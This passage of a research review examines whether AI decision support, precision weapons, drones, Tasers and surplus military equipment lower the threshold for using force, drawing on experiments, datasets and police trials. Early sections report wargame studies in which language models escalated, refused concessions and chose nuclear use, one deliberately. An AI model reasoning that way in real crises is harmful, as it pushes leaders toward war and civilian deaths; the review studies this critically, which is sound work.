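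Models may advise differently from how they play these games. Payne's models acted as leaders in a contest for territory that always ended with a winner, so conceding looked like losing. A minister who asked the same model how to avoid a war might get a different answer. Payne also had no human players for comparison. In 2024 work that he cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. AI companies have since replaced the models in all of these studies.

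### Whether people follow the advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. The cadets saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was fully tested or still in testing, and whether its opinion was right. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

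Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of the easier rounds, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for cadets, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the cadets' lower automation bias to their education. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after adjustment for practice scores. But the cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar.

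Both groups turned down correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust a machine even when it is right. The figure is probably too high. There were 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, which gives about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept that answer would have counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from a cadet's confidence in their first answer.

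Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as fully tested, while it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or a machine. The description was assigned at random and was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a reassuring label was enough to persuade some of them.

Israeli military personnel distrusted software more when the decision was about killing. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of an AI targeting system. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 participants. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was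 largest when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants saw more of the evidence behind a recommendation.

The abstract presents this kind of explanation as an improvement because it led to more thoughtful evaluation. Its effect on the threshold for force depends on how the gap closed. If people began to approve more of the software's strikes, the explanation removed a restraint that their distrust had provided.

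Officers' distrust of the software may also be too weak to offset the number of targets it proposes. Suppose officers approve half of the 10 targets that human analysts propose, but only a third of the 90 that software proposes. Strikes would rise from 5 to 30, even though the officers trust the software less. Neither experiment varied the number of recommendations.

The participants also judged invented cases, and their answers had no real consequences. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and observed what people did instead of asking them. Its participants did not always give weight to the AI's data either. Automatic deference therefore looks less common than critics of military AI often assume. But Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures required staff to trust software more than its accuracy justified, the same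 errors would occur even if the individuals were unbiased.

### Trust among senior officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an experiment with officers who might advise on war. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers (Lushenko, 2024, *Trust but verify*), and they were not a representative sample. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology, in which nine features varied at random, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

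Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. The highest number cut trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The greatest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared human control, and a large contribution to the mission raised it by only 0.05. Whether China or France also had the technology made no clear difference. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

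Lushenko presents this survey as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, but the officers read about an army adopting a new technology during a large war. In a 2024 article, he described the same survey as being about machines on the battlefield. He argues that officers use much the same criteria at every level of war, but the survey doesn't test that. An officer who wants a precise, supervised targeting system may view software that recommends starting a war quite differently.

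He also surveyed nearly 500 cadets in university officer training, who were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets' better results at spotting aircraft may therefore not hold for all young officers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the hypothesis directly, because none varied the number of options or the effort needed to produce them. Chupilkin offered only one invasion plan, to accept or decline. The games gave every player the same list of 27 or 30 actions, and no people made the choices. The cadets identified aircraft, the Israeli personnel judged individual strikes in an armed conflict, and the war-college officers rated their trust.

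In a direct test, officers and civilian officials could read about one crisis, such as armed smuggling across a border, and have an hour to prepare a recommendation. They would have to spend time to obtain each option. The researchers would write all the options in advance, so a strike plan would be equally good whether it took one minute or twenty to obtain. Participants could always recommend doing nothing.

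| Group | Time for a strike plan | Time for a proposal to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Software for strikes | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Software for talks | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Software for both | 1 minute | 1 minute |

The researchers would record whether each participant recommends force and, separately, how many targets they would strike. If the hypothesis is right, the group with software for strikes should choose force more often than the group with none. If the group with software for both chooses force no more often than the group with none, the cause is the lopsided list, and a balanced list would remove the effect. If that group also chooses force more often, the software leads people to choose force for some other reason, perhaps because strike plans come with firmer numbers.

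A long list of strikes could also make participants more likely to use force simply because it gives them more options to choose from. To check for this, half of the participants could say whether they would use force before they see any options. Another version of the experiment could make the forecasts more accurate without adding options. If better information prevents force, participants in that version should reject more of the bad plans.

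If 30 percent of the group without software would use force, such an experiment would need about 360 people in each group, or more than 1,400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent. Lin-Greenberg had 78 officers, but the Israeli study recruited more than 2,000 military personnel, so a sample of that size is feasible.

*Black Box Warfare* comes closest to real conditions, but Lin-Greenberg's comparison of ground forces, bombers and drones is more relevant to the question because he changed the cost of force and asked whether officers would use it. Assaad and Williams mention a wargame in which AI systems misread human deterrence signals and made escalation more likely. That wargame tested how machines respond to people, whereas the hypothesis concerns how people respond to a list. Shereshevsky raises the related open question of whether armies in bitter urban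 wars would destroy much less without decision-support systems. This concerns how much force armies use once a war has begun.

### Safeguards

In August 2025 a research project at the Australian National University published recommendations on AI in decisions to go to war, which Erskine collected in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. Several address problems that appeared in the experiments.

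The large differences between models, and between settings of one model, are the easiest to act on. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks recommends that defence ministries write contracts that give them a clear view of a system's data, training and limits. She also suggests testing how allies' systems interact, both as partners and as opponents. Such tests could reveal that two governments' software gives opposite advice on the same crisis. Assaad and Williams recommend that experts formally assess the risks and decide in advance which events require a new assessment. A change of temperature or standing instructions should be one of these events, since either could cut escalation by about half in Elbaum and Panter's game.

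Luba Zatsepina, a specialist in nuclear strategy, wants people to oversee every AI system in the nuclear chain of command. This most directly addresses Payne's finding, because his models chose nuclear use with nobody to stop them. It would help less if an official under a deadline had to rely on the same model's analysis. Benjamin Zala's proposal deals with the analysis officials receive before anyone decides whether to use force. He would limit what governments use AI-assisted warning data for, and give priority to tasks such as evading an incoming attack and verifying arms control agreements.

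Deeks also advises against replacing people with machines that are no more accurate. That rule is much harder to apply to the decision to go to war than to aircraft identification, where an experimenter can count the errors. Another of Deeks's proposals is to hold open reviews after AI errors. These would give officers better grounds for trusting a system than a label saying it has been tested, and would show planners how overoptimistic past forecasts had been. But reviews of errors in the field would miss strikes that officials considered and rejected.

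Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who study trust between rival states, propose using AI to help leaders see when an opponent is acting out of fear, and how their own actions may have caused it. This could counter the models' failure to make any concessions, but only if the models do it well. Software can also misread an opponent, as when GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's deliberate escalation to poor judgement in one of Payne's games. Wheeler and Holmes therefore want leaders to keep talking to each other directly.

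None of these measures would correct a list with far more strike plans than proposals for talks. In the missing experiment, results from the group with software for both would show whether asking for equal numbers of each is enough.

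## The historical record: capability, precision weapons and drones

Unlike experiments with invented crises, the historical record covers real decisions, but governments do not acquire weapons at random. They build forces partly because they expect to use them. If a country buys landing ships because it plans to seize an island, landing ships and invasions will be correlated even though the plan came before the ships. This problem, called reverse causation, affects nearly every comparison between heavily and lightly armed governments.

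### Whether stronger forces see more use

Fordham (2004), in *A Very Sharp Sword*, examined whether US military capability affects the use of force, and the reverse. Past uses of force shaped the forces that the country built later. But he found only weak evidence that leaders could anticipate their current needs, so planning for expected wars explains little of the link between the two. He concluded that greater military capability leads the United States to use force more often. This makes sense because warships take years to build, so a president in a crisis usually has the fleet that earlier presidents ordered.

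The result is still a correlation, though its most obvious rival explanation is weaker. An ambitious government might both buy more weapons and intervene more, without having any particular war in mind.

Fordham also found that the link between military spending and the use of force had weakened as the armed forces moved towards fewer, more valuable weapons and better-paid personnel. If the budget and the price of each aircraft both double, the president has no more aircraft to send than before. Drones reverse that trend. At the prices Zegart gives, one F-22 costs as much as ten Reapers. Fordham's reasoning implies that cheap drones should strengthen the link again, but he published in 2004, too early to test this.

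*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), the widest recent test, compares military spending with later conflicts in 161 countries over 75 years. It counts a conflict wherever a government fought over territory or political power and at least 25 people died in battle in a year. By that measure, countries were in conflict 26 percent of the time, mostly in civil wars. When a country raised its spending by 12 percent, a typical yearly change, its risk of conflict did not measurably rise over the next two or three years. Ten years later the risk was 2 percent lower, equivalent to a fall from 26 percent to about 25.5 percent.

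Reverse causation should push these estimates up, because governments that expect a war spend more beforehand. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore treat them as upper limits and conclude that spending slightly reduces conflict. But other influences could push the estimates down. For example, a decade of economic growth pays for a larger army and also makes rebellion less attractive, and comparing each country with itself over time doesn't remove that effect.

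The same 12 percent rise in spending was associated with 3.4 percent fewer deaths on the spender's side but 1.8 percent more battle deaths overall, so opponents made up a larger share of the dead. Conflict did not increase overall, perhaps because better-armed governments also deter more opponents. This suggests that protecting its own soldiers is not enough to make a government fight. The long-run risk of conflict fell by 3.6 percent in democracies but rose by 0.84 percent in autocracies.

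These results are compatible with Fordham's because he studied one powerful state's uses of force, while the 25-death minimum leaves out most small strikes, such as a single raid like the one on Al Kibar. A RAND study of American troops stationed abroad similarly found that a large presence may deter wars between states but provoke more military incidents short of war. Cheap force could therefore make small attacks more common and large wars rarer.

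Over longer periods, the growth of military power has not brought more wars between states. Harrison (2011) notes that the number of wars each year has been flat or falling since 1826, and that the chance of any two states fighting has fallen since 1950. Harrison adds that if conflict is nevertheless becoming more frequent, the most likely reason is "Because we can".

### Counting American interventions

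The Military Intervention Project at Tufts University set out to list every American military intervention since 1776. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) reports almost 400, about twice as many as in the leading earlier dataset. Half took place between 1950 and 2019, and more than a quarter after the Cold War. These rounded totals imply averages of about one intervention a year before 1950, 2.4 from 1950 to 1990 and 3.4 from 1991 to 2019.

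Toft calls the current pattern "kinetic diplomacy", meaning diplomacy conducted solely through armed force. She and Kushi argue that if the United States mainly intervened to protect itself, it should have done so less once it had no rival of similar strength. The central puzzle on the Military Intervention Project's *MIP Research* page is that the country relies more on force although it faces fewer threats.

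A falling threshold for force would explain that, but so would other changes from the same period. The Soviet collapse removed the opponent most likely to retaliate. Precision weapons became common in the same decade, and governments increasingly gave humanitarian reasons for intervening, as in Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo. A yearly count cannot separate these causes. The count may also be higher because there are far more countries to intervene in than in 1800, and because recent small operations are better recorded than old ones.

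Kushi and Toft also report that American special forces are active in three-quarters of the world's countries, while ambassadors are working in only a third. This is weak evidence of a preference for force, since many of those soldiers are there to train friendly armies.

The number of interventions in a dataset depends heavily on how it defines them. A dataset presented by NSI (2019) contains only 145 American interventions between 1898 and 2016. A ground operation had to exceed 100 person-years, or 1,200 troops for a month, and a naval one needed a carrier strike group or its earlier equivalent. An air operation qualified if the aircraft carried out strikes. Gibler and Miller (2023) reworked older data on disputes between states from 1816 to 2014, adding minimum and maximum estimates of deaths so that researchers can check whether a trend holds when they count only the deadlier cases.

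A researcher studying the threshold for force needs data on the smallest operations, since cheap tools should make those more common first. The NSI rules exclude small commando raids. The longer Tufts list can include them, but its coverage depends more on how well people recorded them. If a list counts a drone campaign of several hundred strikes as one intervention, it doesn't measure the volume of force.

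Experts' descriptions of American policy have changed too. The Stimson Center's *Defining Moment* (1998) described presidents since Vietnam as usually turning to force reluctantly. RAND's *Why U.S. Military Interventions Fail and What to Do About It* (2023) describes a strong bias towards intervention, with immediate pressure for a military response when a crisis begins. The September 11 attacks happened between the two reports, so the change may have little to do with weapons.

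### Guided bombs and cruise missiles

In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft used about 227,000 bombs and missiles, of which about 17,000 (8 percent) were guided, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*. The guided share rose to roughly 30 percent over Serbia and Kosovo in 1999 and to more than half in Afghanistan in 2001. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the share was 68 percent (nearly 20,000 of about 29,000).

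The number of guided weapons used was similar in the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, while the number of unguided ones fell from about 210,000 to 9,000. This is strong evidence that precision can substitute for heavier bombing, especially as the 2003 war had the larger aim of overthrowing the Iraqi government. But precision does not explain the whole reduction. In 1991 the coalition bombed a much larger army for more than five weeks before its ground attack, and by 2003 defeat and 12 years of sanctions had weakened that army. The comparison concerns only how much force the United States used, because it had already chosen war in both cases.

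The cruise-missile strikes of the 1990s, none of which required an American pilot to fly over the target, are better evidence about the decision to start using force. In June 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered 23 missiles fired at Iraq's intelligence headquarters in response to a plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. In 1996 American forces fired 44 at air defences in southern Iraq after Iraqi troops had attacked a Kurdish city in the north. In August 1998 American forces fired more than 70 at camps in Afghanistan and a medicine factory in Sudan, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa.

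Without the missiles, Clinton might still have acted. When President Ronald Reagan blamed Libya for bombing a Berlin nightclub in 1986, he sent crewed bombers and lost two airmen. The 1993 strike may have replaced a raid of that kind. The 1998 strike on Afghanistan looks more like an attack that would not have happened without missiles, because the camps lay far inland, where commandos would have had no friendly base nearby and bombers would have had to cross other countries' airspace.

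Micah Zenko studied 36 limited operations of this kind in *Between Threats and War* (2010). Just over half achieved all their military aims, but only about 6 percent achieved all their political aims. In 1998, for example, the missiles hit the Afghan camps, but Osama bin Laden survived and al-Qaeda continued its attacks. Zenko also found that senior civilian officials tended to favour such operations more than senior officers did, as Albright did in her argument with Powell.

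A 6 percent success rate doesn't by itself make these operations foolish. At that rate, a strike's expected benefit exceeds its cost if solving the problem is worth more than about 17 times that cost. If missiles had lowered the threshold for force, one would expect many cheap attempts and few political successes. But presidents may also have used limited strikes mainly on problems that sanctions and talks had already failed to solve, in which case the success rate would be low whatever the weapon cost.

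### Whether precision reduces total harm

Guided weapons can also increase deaths by leading commanders to attack targets they would otherwise have left alone, as the drones did in the example of the ten hideouts. A commander may refuse to drop an unguided bomb on an army office in a city because it would probably kill 40 neighbours, but approve a guided one that would probably kill three.

In May 1999 an American bomber hit a building in Belgrade with five guided bombs. Planners had identified it as a Yugoslav arms agency, but it was the Chinese embassy, and three people died. The bombs went where the crew aimed them. NATO would have been far less likely to attack a single building in that part of the city with unguided bombs, so precision made both the strike and the mistake possible.

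Drones can extend the range of possible targets without firing anything. A report by the Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) describes how unarmed drones help other aircraft to strike, including where an attack would otherwise be too dangerous, too politically risky or physically impossible. In one such operation, other aircraft destroyed more than 200 vehicles, but the operation received little attention outside the region. Major news agencies did report an armed drone strike that same month, which killed five people in a house in Datta Khel, Pakistan. Counting only the missiles that drones fire therefore underestimates how much force they make possible.

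Death counts also omit other harms. In Yemen between 2010 and 2012, drone strikes drove about 5 percent of nearby people from the area even when no civilians died, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*. Within an hour of a strike, phone calls doubled in a 15-mile radius.

The case for guided weapons still holds in a war that would happen anyway. If the coalition had fought the 2003 invasion with the bombs used in 1991, it would probably have killed many more civilians.

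### How drones spread

In 2016 almost a dozen states had armed drones. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued that drones would rarely win wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. They expected governments to keep using drones against terrorists and domestic opponents. According to Disanto's (2016) summary, they also thought drones might help keep the peace by making it easier for states to watch disputed borders.

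The prediction about domestic opponents has held up well. The one about wars between states looks weaker since 2020, when Azerbaijan used Turkish-made drones to destroy about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. Scholars still disagree about how much the drones mattered. *The drone revolution?* reviews the dispute and concludes that the effect of drones depends on the type of war, the political aims and the kind of drone. One analyst it cites, Joël Postma, argues that drones were not decisive in Azerbaijan's victory because they cannot hold territory.

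Many more governments and armed groups now use drones. These figures come from Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a research body. The deaths in 2018 and the deaths per strike are calculated from its percentages.

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| States using drones | 16 | 40 |
| Armed groups that attacked with drones | 6 | 91 |
| Drone strikes | 421 | 4,957 |
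| Deaths from drone strikes | About 1,100 | More than 3,000 |
| Deaths per strike | About 2.7 | About 0.6 |

Strikes rose nearly twelvefold while deaths less than tripled. This is partly because of Ukraine, which had 30 percent of the strikes in 2023 but under 8 percent of the deaths. Elsewhere, strikes still killed only about 0.8 people each on average. Users of cheap drones seem to attack far more often and kill fewer people each time.

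The growth is probably smaller than the table suggests. The figures come from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world. It did not reach global coverage until about 2019, so some strikes in 2018 may be missing. Incomplete coverage can't explain the jump from 2023 to 2024, however. Just Security's *Drones Are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* gives 4,525 drone attacks for 2023, which differs slightly from the table's count though it comes from the same database, and 19,704 for 2024. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 armed groups that had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

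More drone strikes do not necessarily mean more force, because a drone can replace a mortar or a crewed aircraft. ACLED recorded more than 185,000 violent events of all kinds in 2025, about the same as in 2024 and nearly twice as many as in 2021. Even if none of the drone attacks in 2024 would have happened without drones, they would directly account for only about a fifth of the increase since 2021, though drones may also have encouraged other violence. ACLED blames the increase on the erosion of democratic and international norms, which would fit the view that political rules matter more than tools.

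Reverse causation affects this record too, since governments with enemies have more reason to buy drones. *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examines which states pursued and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Security threats such as terrorism were one factor, and after 2010 non-democracies became significantly more likely to acquire armed drones. A simple comparison of states with and without drones would therefore also reflect differences in threats and political systems.

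### Drones in civil wars

*How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that drones make civil wars easier to start, draw in foreign governments and prolong the fighting. It relies on individual cases and does not test the argument statistically.

Schwartz and colleagues expect more rebellions because a commercial drone costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, while a military helicopter costs several million. But their main examples, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria and the Karenni rebels in Myanmar, built their drones during wars already under way. These cases show that drones help rebels fight, but not that cheap drones led an otherwise peaceful group to take up arms. Schwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that governments can use drones to detect a rebellion early, citing China's surveillance of Xinjiang.

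The argument about foreign governments bears more directly on the threshold for using force. China was reluctant to send troops into Myanmar's civil war but supplied the military government with drones. In Sudan, Iran provided drones to the army and the United Arab Emirates provided them to its enemy, the Rapid Support Forces, despite a UN arms embargo. Neither risked many of its own people. But foreign governments armed their allies in civil wars long before drones existed, and some of these governments might have sent guns or aircraft if drones had not been available.

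Schwartz and colleagues point out that the Congolese rebel group M23 had no air support in its failed rebellion of 2012 and 2013, whereas Rwandan drone strikes helped it capture the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. But UN experts also reported thousands of Rwandan soldiers in eastern Congo during the second rebellion, so the drones were only part of what changed.

Drones can also make intervention riskier. *The drone revolution?* describes Yemen's Houthi rebels as an early example of an armed group using drones to coerce a foreign state that had intervened against it. A government deciding whether to join such a war would have to expect attacks on its own territory.

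Schwartz and colleagues think drones prolong wars because constant surveillance makes surprise attacks difficult and exposes troops to strikes by cheap drones. This has helped Ukraine hold off a larger army. In Sudan, drones gave the Rapid Support Forces a way to counter the army's aircraft. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, reported that drone strikes killed more than 1,000 Sudanese civilians between January and May 2026, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa*.

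Ethiopia is the most relevant case for the choice between fighting and negotiating. Schwartz and colleagues say that cheap drones arguably made its government less willing to negotiate peace, and ECFR's *Deadly skies* (2025) describes trigger-happy governments that wanted quick victories but entered long, deadly wars. Yet the Ethiopian government signed a peace agreement with Tigrayan leaders in November 2022, after drones had helped its army turn back a Tigrayan advance. Drones may have both delayed talks and produced the military result that made a settlement possible. Since then the government has fought insurgents in other regions.

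Kurtz, Lacher and Tull doubt that drones give either side much of a strategic advantage in Africa's wars, because the terrain, distances and opposing forces rarely suit drones. Yet African governments have made at least 15 drone deals a year since 2020, according to Allen (2025) in *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*. If Kurtz and colleagues are right, leaders who expect a quick victory may start or continue wars that drones cannot win.

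Azerbaijan may be the best example of a government that changed its mind about using force after acquiring drones. It lost control of Nagorno-Karabakh and surrounding land in a war that ended in 1994, then negotiated, with occasional fighting, for 26 years. In 2020 it attacked with its new drones and recovered much of the land in six weeks. But it had also spent years of oil income on other weapons and had strong Turkish support. Under Fearon's bargaining model, the cause of the war would be the whole shift in power, including the drones.

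### Statistical tests of drones

Few researchers have tested across many countries whether drones lead to more conflict. In a master's thesis, *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, Hung (2024) analysed pairs of countries between 2000 and 2020, adjusting for wealth, military strength, type of government and alliances. Small states with armed drones were in neither more nor fewer conflicts than those without. This is a correlation, and the design is weak because few small states had armed drones for most of that period. If some bought them because they expected conflict, that would also hide a deterrent effect.

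It also matters whether drone strikes reduce terrorism, because a government facing more attacks has more reasons to strike again. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied 18 countries from 2001 to 2019 and found less terrorism where governments had armed drone programmes. They compared each country with itself over time and accounted for worldwide trends, but a government that acquires drones may improve its police and intelligence in the same years, which could also reduce terrorism.

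Anouk Rigterink's study of Pakistan, summarised in *The drone revolution?*, is narrower but less vulnerable to such problems. Rigterink compared the months after American strikes that hit their target with the months after strikes that missed. Whether a missile hits depends partly on luck, so the two groups should be otherwise similar. Terrorist attacks were more frequent in the six months after a hit than after a miss. Both results can be true, since a whole programme may reduce terrorism through surveillance even if successful strikes on militants provoke revenge.

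Alfano, Clarr and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Drones* that American drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen were significantly more likely before US elections. Piloted strikes, which are less popular with voters, did not increase. Drone strikes could not have influenced election dates, which the law fixes. If wartime needs had happened to peak before elections, piloted strikes should have increased too.

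When skies over a target country were unusually cloudy before an election, the United States postponed strikes or carried them out in another country. Alfano and colleagues take this as a further sign that presidents value the popularity a strike brings. A less cynical explanation is that crews and analysts who could not see targets in one country looked for them in another, but this would not explain why drone strikes become more common before elections.

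They also found more drone strikes in weeks when television news covered the president more negatively. This evidence is weaker because it is correlational, and a foreign crisis could produce both bad coverage and strikes, though piloted strikes again showed no such pattern. If the explanation is political, a president may gain domestically by using a popular weapon. But the United States already had forces or drones operating in all four countries, so the extra strikes show that politics affected the timing and perhaps the volume of force, not whether any president began a campaign because drones were popular.

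## Police equipment: randomised and before-and-after studies

Policing allows better tests of new tools than war does. The United States has more than 15,000 state and local police agencies, and they don't all get new equipment in the same year, so a researcher can compare a department before and after a delivery, and with similar departments that received nothing. By contrast, Azerbaijan went to war in 2020 with its drones, other new weapons and Turkish support all in place, which makes the drones' effect hard to isolate. Police also use force often enough to provide large samples. Officers in England and Wales recorded 958,356 forceful tactics in 2022/23, nearly half of them handcuffing, according to *The compounding effect*. And a police chief can randomly assign which officers carry a weapon on which days.

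The results apply only partly to war. A suspect can't retaliate as a state can, and an officer often decides within seconds and without advisers. But officers also choose between talking, waiting and using force, and they do so far more often than any minister.

### A Taser on some shifts

A Taser is a stun gun that disables people with an electric shock. Simply comparing officers who carry one with officers who don't would be misleading. *Policing with (and without) Tasers* (2026) notes that officers authorised to carry Tasers in England and Wales are concentrated in frontline roles, where they would meet more violence anyway.

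The City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district, avoided this problem when it began issuing Tasers to frontline officers. In an experiment between June 2016 and June 2017, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019, *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*) randomly chose 400 frontline shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Police dealt with 5,981 incidents during the experiment. The study counted anything from restraint and handcuffs to CS spray, an irritant like tear gas, as force, according to the University of Cambridge, where the lead researcher, Barak Ariel, works.

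Officers carrying a Taser used force 48 percent more often than officers on shifts where no one carried one. Their colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used force 19 percent more often, and the rise across the whole police force was 23 percent. Officers drew the Taser only nine times and fired it twice, so nearly all the extra force was of kinds they could have used before. If the 23 percent is a weighted average of the other two figures, roughly 70 percent of the increase came from officers who weren't carrying a Taser.

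Ariel's explanation is the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. Leonard Berkowitz first demonstrated it in 1967, in a laboratory experiment where people gave electric shocks with a rifle in view, and others have replicated it 78 times. On this account, suspects notice the Taser and turn hostile, and officers respond with more force. On Taser shifts, suspects assaulted officers six times and members of the public made five complaints, compared with three assaults and nine complaints on the other shifts. These numbers are too small to show who started the extra confrontations. If Tasers made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as nine to five about 40 percent of the time.

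The Tasers may have changed how officers behaved. An officer with a Taser in reserve, or with a colleague who has one, may grab a suspect's arm sooner because the risk of losing the struggle is smaller. That would be a lower threshold for force, even if nobody fired a Taser. Ariel accepts that the trial doesn't open the "black box" of officers' decisions. He and his colleagues suggest hiding the Tasers. A trial of that would help separate the explanations, because a hidden Taser can't provoke a suspect but can still embolden an officer. The City police said they were looking at a different holster or position.

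The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that controllers send Taser carriers to the more dangerous incidents, where they naturally use more force (PoliticsHome, *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*). This is a good objection to the 48 percent figure, because the lottery assigned Tasers to shifts and not to incidents. It is much weaker against the 23 percent figure, because somebody has to attend the dangerous incidents on every shift. If controllers had only shifted these incidents to Taser carriers, the other officers should have used less force, but they used more. Officers may still have recorded force more carefully on Taser shifts, because they knew they were in a study and which shifts had Tasers.

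The Federation also argues that in 85 percent of incidents nationally where an officer draws a Taser, aiming its red dot at the person ends the incident without a discharge. This shows Tasers replacing more severe force only if the officer would otherwise have used it. In 2022/23 police in England and Wales recorded 33,351 uses of Tasers and similar devices, and they fired guns 11 times. Even if Tasers had prevented a hundred shootings, more than 99 percent of those uses would have replaced something milder than a gun, or nothing. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, a review of 19 articles, found signs that Tasers injure fewer people than batons or police dogs, and that pepper spray injures the fewest, but rated the evidence weak.

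### Free military equipment

American police have received much heavier equipment at almost no cost. In 1990 Congress allowed the Defense Department to give surplus property to police, mainly for drug enforcement, and in 1997 it made the scheme, now called the 1033 programme, permanent. An agency requests an item and gives a reason, and if officials approve, it pays only for delivery. The items range from assault rifles and mine-resistant vehicles to office supplies (Bove and Gavrilova 2017, *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier*). The value of transfers rose from under $30 million in 2006 to almost $500 million in 2012. *Federal Militarization of Law Enforcement Must End* (Lawrence and O'Brien) reports that nearly 10,000 jurisdictions have received more than $7 billion of equipment. A federal rule required agencies to use what they received within a year, which resembles the garbage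 can model, in which organisations have solutions and look for problems to apply them to.

In 2014 police with armoured vehicles and rifles confronted protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, after an officer killed Michael Brown, an unarmed teenager. This raised the questions of whether such equipment made police more violent and whether it reduced crime.

In *Militarization and police violence* (2017), Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues counted killings by police in the counties of Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire from 2006 to 2014. Those were the only states that their source, a database called Fatal Encounters, covered when they began, according to their summary in The Monkey Cage, *Does military equipment lead police officers to be more violent* (2017). After adjusting for population, income, race, violent crime and drug use, they estimated that a county that received no military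 equipment could expect 0.29 killings a year and a county that received the most could expect 0.66, or 129 percent more.

That figure compares the two ends of the range, so it overstates what an ordinary delivery might do. Departments that expected violence may also have asked for more equipment. To address this, Delehanty and colleagues counted the dogs officers shot, which no department plans for. Expected dog killings rose from 0.009 a year in counties without equipment to 0.161 in those with the most. The check is clever but imperfect, because a department that plans more drug raids may order more equipment and also encounter more dogs. The dog result was statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

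Bove and Gavrilova studied crime across the country. Rising crime may prompt a department to ask for equipment, so they needed a source of variation that local crime couldn't cause. They used military spending. After years of high spending, the Pentagon had more surplus to give away, and counties that habitually applied got more of it. A 10 percent increase in aid led to 5.9 fewer crimes per 100,000 people, about a quarter of one percent. They valued the benefit at $112,000 for equipment worth $5,800. Arrests didn't change, so they concluded that the equipment worked by deterring crime. They found no effect on the number of suspects police killed. In a study published the same year, Matthew Harris and colleagues also found less crime, along with fewer assaults on officers and more arrests for drugs and weapons.

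The Trump administration used these crime studies in 2017 to justify lifting restrictions that Barack Obama had imposed after Ferguson. Two later studies reexamined the data.

Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues, in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, first reproduced the earlier results from the same 2014 records. Those records listed equipment by county, although individual agencies receive it. Suppose a suburb gets an armoured vehicle and its crimes stay at 200, while crimes in a city in the same county fall from 1,000 to 900 for unrelated reasons. The county's figures would show crime falling from 1,200 to 1,100 after the vehicle arrived. Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020) explains that the records also didn't show whether an agency had used an item, broken it or passed it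 on. When the researchers compared the 2014 records with those from 2018, some counties were listed as having weapons in one set but not the other, according to LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020). When they used the newer data, which was organised by agency, they no longer found a reduction in crime.

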